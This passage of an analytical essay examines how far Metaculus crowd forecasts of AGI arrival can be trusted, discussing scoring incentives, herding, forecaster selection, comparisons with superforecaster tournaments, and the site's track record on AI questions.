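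At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Differences in definition can't explain most of the gap between these forecasts. AI that automates all white-collar work is at least as demanding a milestone as LEAP's AGI, apart from the cost limit and the need for the panel to agree, yet the AI Futures forecasters expect it about two decades sooner. Some of the gap may reflect the six months of news between the forecasts, but most of it must come from different beliefs about AI progress.

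## How far can the crowd behind the date be trusted?

Most of the gap between the Metaculus dates and other forecasts comes from different beliefs about AI progress, so it matters how well founded the crowd's beliefs are. There are five reasons for doubt. The site offers very little reward for accuracy on questions that take this long to resolve, and forecasters can see the crowd's date and copy it. Many of them may have stopped paying attention, and the rest may be unusually excited about AI. The crowd's record on AI questions is mixed, and almost none of it covers forecasts made five or more years ahead.

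### What a good forecast earns

All Metaculus scores are based on the log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On a date question, it is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual date. The Baseline score compares the forecast with a flat curve that treats every date in the range as equally likely. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100.

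The log score is "proper", which means forecasters can expect to score best by entering the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect a Baseline score of +28 from entering 80%, but only +21 from entering 90%, because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large.

The AGI questions offer too small a reward for accurate forecasts. Metaculus averages each score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. The strong question is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199. If it resolved on 15 April 2030, about 95% of its 179-year scoring period would count as zero. A forecaster who had earned the maximum Baseline score of 183 every day since the opening would end up with about 10 points, and one who joined in December 2026 and did equally well would get about three.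 For comparison, the median Baseline score on Metaculus questions about dates and quantities is 14.

Medals don't help readers judge the forecasters either. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, an accuracy leaderboard counts only questions scheduled to close within its period, and a question that closes early stays on its original leaderboard. The leaderboard period for the AGI questions can't end before 2199.

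Both rules guard against a bias in early scoring. Suppose ten five-year questions each have a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week, and otherwise resolve No after five years. If the site gave full credit early, a forecaster who had said 99% on all ten would have a near-perfect record for years, because every question resolved so far would have resolved Yes. The AGI questions are lopsided in the same way, so full early credit would favor people who always say "soon". The zeros remove that bias, but they leave forecasters with little reason to spend time on the question or revise their answer later.

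Even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about points whenever they arrive. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a skilled forecaster on another site who expected "a lot of points" if a question resolved Yes. It could resolve No only in about five years, and by then, he wrote, "I wouldn't care". On AGI questions, this attitude pulls the forecast date earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI before 2031 and expects to have left Metaculus by then. They expect to see a score only if AGI arrives before 2031, so they maximize that score by putting nearly all the probability before 2031, although they think a later date is more likely.

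The prospect of catastrophe creates the opposite incentive. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* points out that a market can't reward a correct prediction if the event prevents the payout, and many people think human-level AI might cause human extinction. A Metaculus user, quoted in the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, half-joked that the best strategy on the site's human extinction question is to enter the lowest probability allowed, because if that forecast is wrong, nobody will be around to care about the score. A forecaster who expects early AGI to be deadly has a similar reason to favor late dates. The effect should be weaker for AGI questions, since administrators could resolve them as soon as a system met the criteria, well before any disaster.

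There is no evidence that many people distort their AGI forecasts in either direction. With so few points at stake, forecasters have little reason to do so and are more likely to neglect their forecasts.

Some of Sempere and Lawsen's other complaints matter less for these questions. In their simulation of a five-question tournament, a perfect forecaster could raise the chance of a top-three finish from 13.5% to 17.3% by misreporting two forecasts. This is a problem in small prize contests, but not for a question that stays open until 2200. In late 2023, Metaculus replaced the points system they criticized, and it credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score.

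### Copying the crowd

Forecasters herd when they move towards the visible crowd forecast instead of adding independent judgment. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, but it seems to have hidden the one on the weak question for only two days in January 2020. Everyone who forecast after that could see the crowd's answer before giving their own.

Some forecasters do draw on the community median. The one who moved to 2026 after DeepMind released Gato also said that they tended to "defer somewhat to the community". Another user thought less of Metaculus after seeing people "piling in on the median" on several questions. Sempere and Lawsen estimated that, under the old points system, a new user who entered the median on every question without thinking could reach the site's top 100 within a few months. Metaculus acknowledges that copying still earns decent scores, because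 the crowd beats most of its members.

The cost is that a large crowd may contain much less information than its size suggests. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of 1,800 forecasters have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, their average is about as accurate as that of 10 independent forecasters (1,800 / 180.9). If each person is typically wrong by ten years, the average of 1,800 independent forecasts would typically be wrong by about three months, but with the correlation it would be wrong by more than three years. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because 100 forecasters with the same correlation are already about as accurate as nine independent ones, and no crowd can be more accurate than ten.

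The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it on the AGI questions. It could easily be higher, because even forecasters who never look at the median read the same news and the same few well-known timeline forecasts, which would correlate their errors. The formula also weights all forecasts equally, whereas Metaculus gives recent ones much more weight. That weighting alone reduces 1,800 forecasts to the equivalent of about 165 equally weighted ones.

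The AI Progress Tournament, a set of questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, provides a rough check on whether larger crowds are more accurate. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no link between a question's accuracy and its number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100. If the correlation between forecasters' errors were 0.1, crowds of 25 and 100 would be about as accurate as seven and nine independent forecasters, so any difference would be hard to detect.

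For an individual, however, deferring is usually sensible. Someone who knows little about AI will probably do better by starting from the community prediction than by guessing, and Sempere and Lawsen thought that small personal adjustments might be enough to improve the crowd forecast. But when people copy the median and don't return to update it, their old forecasts make the crowd slower to react to news.

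Forecasters would help by sharing reasons as well as numbers, but the points system rewards them for keeping useful information private. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the site's top ten forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast.

### Who is still forecasting?

The strong question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025, about 1,800 a year later and about 1,900 on 6 December 2026. These are running totals, so they include people who entered a date in 2020 and never returned. Metaculus doesn't show a count of recent forecasts next to the total.

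Comments give a rough idea of activity. The question had 650 comments on 26 February 2026, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, and 686 on 6 December, according to Metaculus. That is about one comment every eight days, in a period when AI models solved famous mathematical problems and the median forecast shifted to a date three years earlier. Many people forecast without commenting, so comments must understate the number of active forecasters.

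Roughly 100 people joined the strong question between those two dates. If theirs were the 100 newest forecasts, they would have about 70% of the total weight. Some earlier forecasters must have updated too, so the newcomers' true share is lower, but a fairly small group could still have produced most of the year's movement. Metaculus gives no points for reaffirming an old forecast, so the people who keep theirs up to date are those who care about the topic for other reasons.

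Probability left on past dates is another sign of neglect. In February 2025, forecasters on the strong question gave a 25% chance of AGI by 10 October 2026. That date passed without a resolution, but by the late October listing the lower quartile had moved to March 2028, so most of the weight belongs to people who have updated. The weak question looks worse because its lower quartile in the same listing had already passed, though neglect may not be the only reason.

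Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records. The headline date now gives more weight to recent forecasts but doesn't account for forecasters' records, so a newcomer's forecast counts for more than an older one from a veteran.

### Are these people unusual?

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are "unusually into AI". People who expect AGI soon have more reason to seek out a question about it, so the median could be too early even if every forecast is sincere. The best test would be to put the same question to skilled forecasters who hadn't chosen the topic.

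In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The superforecasters had proven records, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. One XPT question, described in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, was nearly the same as Metaculus's strong AGI question. It asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on broad knowledge and programming tests, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whereas the Metaculus question requires assembling a model car instead of learning the game.

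The superforecasters' median was 2060, with only a 5% chance before 2035. 80,000 Hours puts their 25% date at 2048. When they finished, on 31 October 2022, the median on Metaculus's strong question was 2040, even though that question also required robotics. The median of the tournament's nine AI specialists was 2046, much closer to Metaculus than the superforecasters' was.

The XPT also tried to solve the reward problem for distant events with "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. People can be scored within months, but the method only works if the other forecasters are well informed, and it gives people another reason to agree. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, while the AI specialists' spread grew by 35%.

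There are reasons not to treat 2060 as the unbiased answer. The superforecasters' views weren't very consistent. In a survey afterwards, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% under a more demanding definition, yet about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. 80,000 Hours adds that they lacked expertise in AI and that some of their predictions about computing power had already proved wrong. They also gave their dates a month before ChatGPT came out.

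Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had spent more time on AI, gave much earlier dates. In January 2023, eight members met to forecast when a system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly knowledgeable person with access to experts. Samotsvety (2023) reported an average chance of 31% by 2030, somewhat above the 28% that 80,000 Hours gives. Individual answers ranged from 20% to 40%, and the members' median dates averaged 2041.

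Samotsvety's forecast was almost two decades earlier than the XPT superforecasters', so skill at forecasting doesn't by itself lead to late dates. But it is hard to say why the groups differed, because Samotsvety's members knew more about AI, had seen ChatGPT, and answered a different question. Samotsvety also warned that members who found AI important might have been more likely to take part, which is the same selection problem on a smaller scale.

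Their average was still later than the strong question's median, which was about 2033 in March 2023. Both comparisons suggest that Metaculus attracted people with short timelines. Whether that made its date less accurate depends on how fast AI progressed.

### The record on AI questions

In March 2023, an outside analyst reported that the community's forecasts on a set of yes-or-no AI questions had a Brier score of 0.237, and called this close to random, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied with a study of all its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about dates or quantities. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

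A score of 0.207 is only slightly better than chance. A well-calibrated forecaster would get the same score by saying either 29% or 71% every time. Metaculus calculated that even if the community's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, bad luck would have given it a worse score nearly a quarter of the time, because the questions were so uncertain. This is a fair reply to the charge of poor calibration, but even well-calibrated forecasts are little help to a reader who wants to know what will happen when they are this uncertain.

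The community did better on the 88 questions about dates and quantities, which are more like the AGI questions. For these, the study averaged the Brier score over every possible cut-off point. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat curve.

An earlier review, from 2021, looked for bias in 16 resolved AI questions about quantities. Eight resolved in the direction of faster or riskier progress than forecast, and eight in the other direction. Only two results fell inside the forecast's middle 50%, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent and the ranges well calibrated, so few would fall there only about 0.2% of the time, so the forecasters were much too confident. On yes-or-no questions about AI developments, they expected 17 or 18 to happen and 11 did, which is weak evidence that they were too optimistic.

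By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in the AI Progress Tournament had resolved. Prieto found that the Metaculus Prediction beat a flat curve about 70% of the time, but its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 on similar questions across the site. It underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

All of this evidence predates mid-2023, and AI has since progressed faster than most people expected. In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100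 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

These results weaken the complaint about selection. In 2022, some XPT teams cited Metaculus' optimism about AI as a reason for longer timelines. Since then, the people most interested in AI have mostly been more accurate about it than generalists with better records on other topics.

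Todd didn't score the Metaculus community, however, and his clearest examples come from benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth and employment by now. The AGI questions are partly about benchmarks and partly about whether someone will build a suitable machine and organize the tests, so a crowd could underestimate the technology and still give a date that is too early.

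### Forecasts made years ahead

A forecast made the day before a question resolves is much easier than one made years earlier. Figures compiled in 2023 separate the two by giving average Brier scores at different times before resolution, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Time before resolution | Community, all topics | Community, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) | 0.128 (46) |
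| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) | 0.119 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) | 0.107 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) | 0.007 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | none | none |

When forecasting a year ahead, the community did slightly worse on AI questions than someone who always said 50%. The Metaculus Prediction did far better, so its removal is a pity, but 13 questions are too few to be sure it was that much more accurate. The three-year row for AI covers only one question, and the community gave about a 46% chance to what happened.

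Prieto found no strong evidence that accuracy was worse on questions with longer horizons, which is some reassurance. But Prieto compared forecasts less than a year ahead with forecasts about two years ahead. The strong question's median is more than three years away, and its upper quartile was almost ten years away in October.

At five years, the table has eight questions, none of them on AI. The community scored worse on those eight than it would have by guessing 50% each time, but eight results are too few to establish much either way. The AGI questions will eventually add two more. If the weak question resolves on its current median date in September 2027, the August 2020 median of 2032 will have been about five years too late, and the 2050 median from earlier in 2020 more than 20 years too late.
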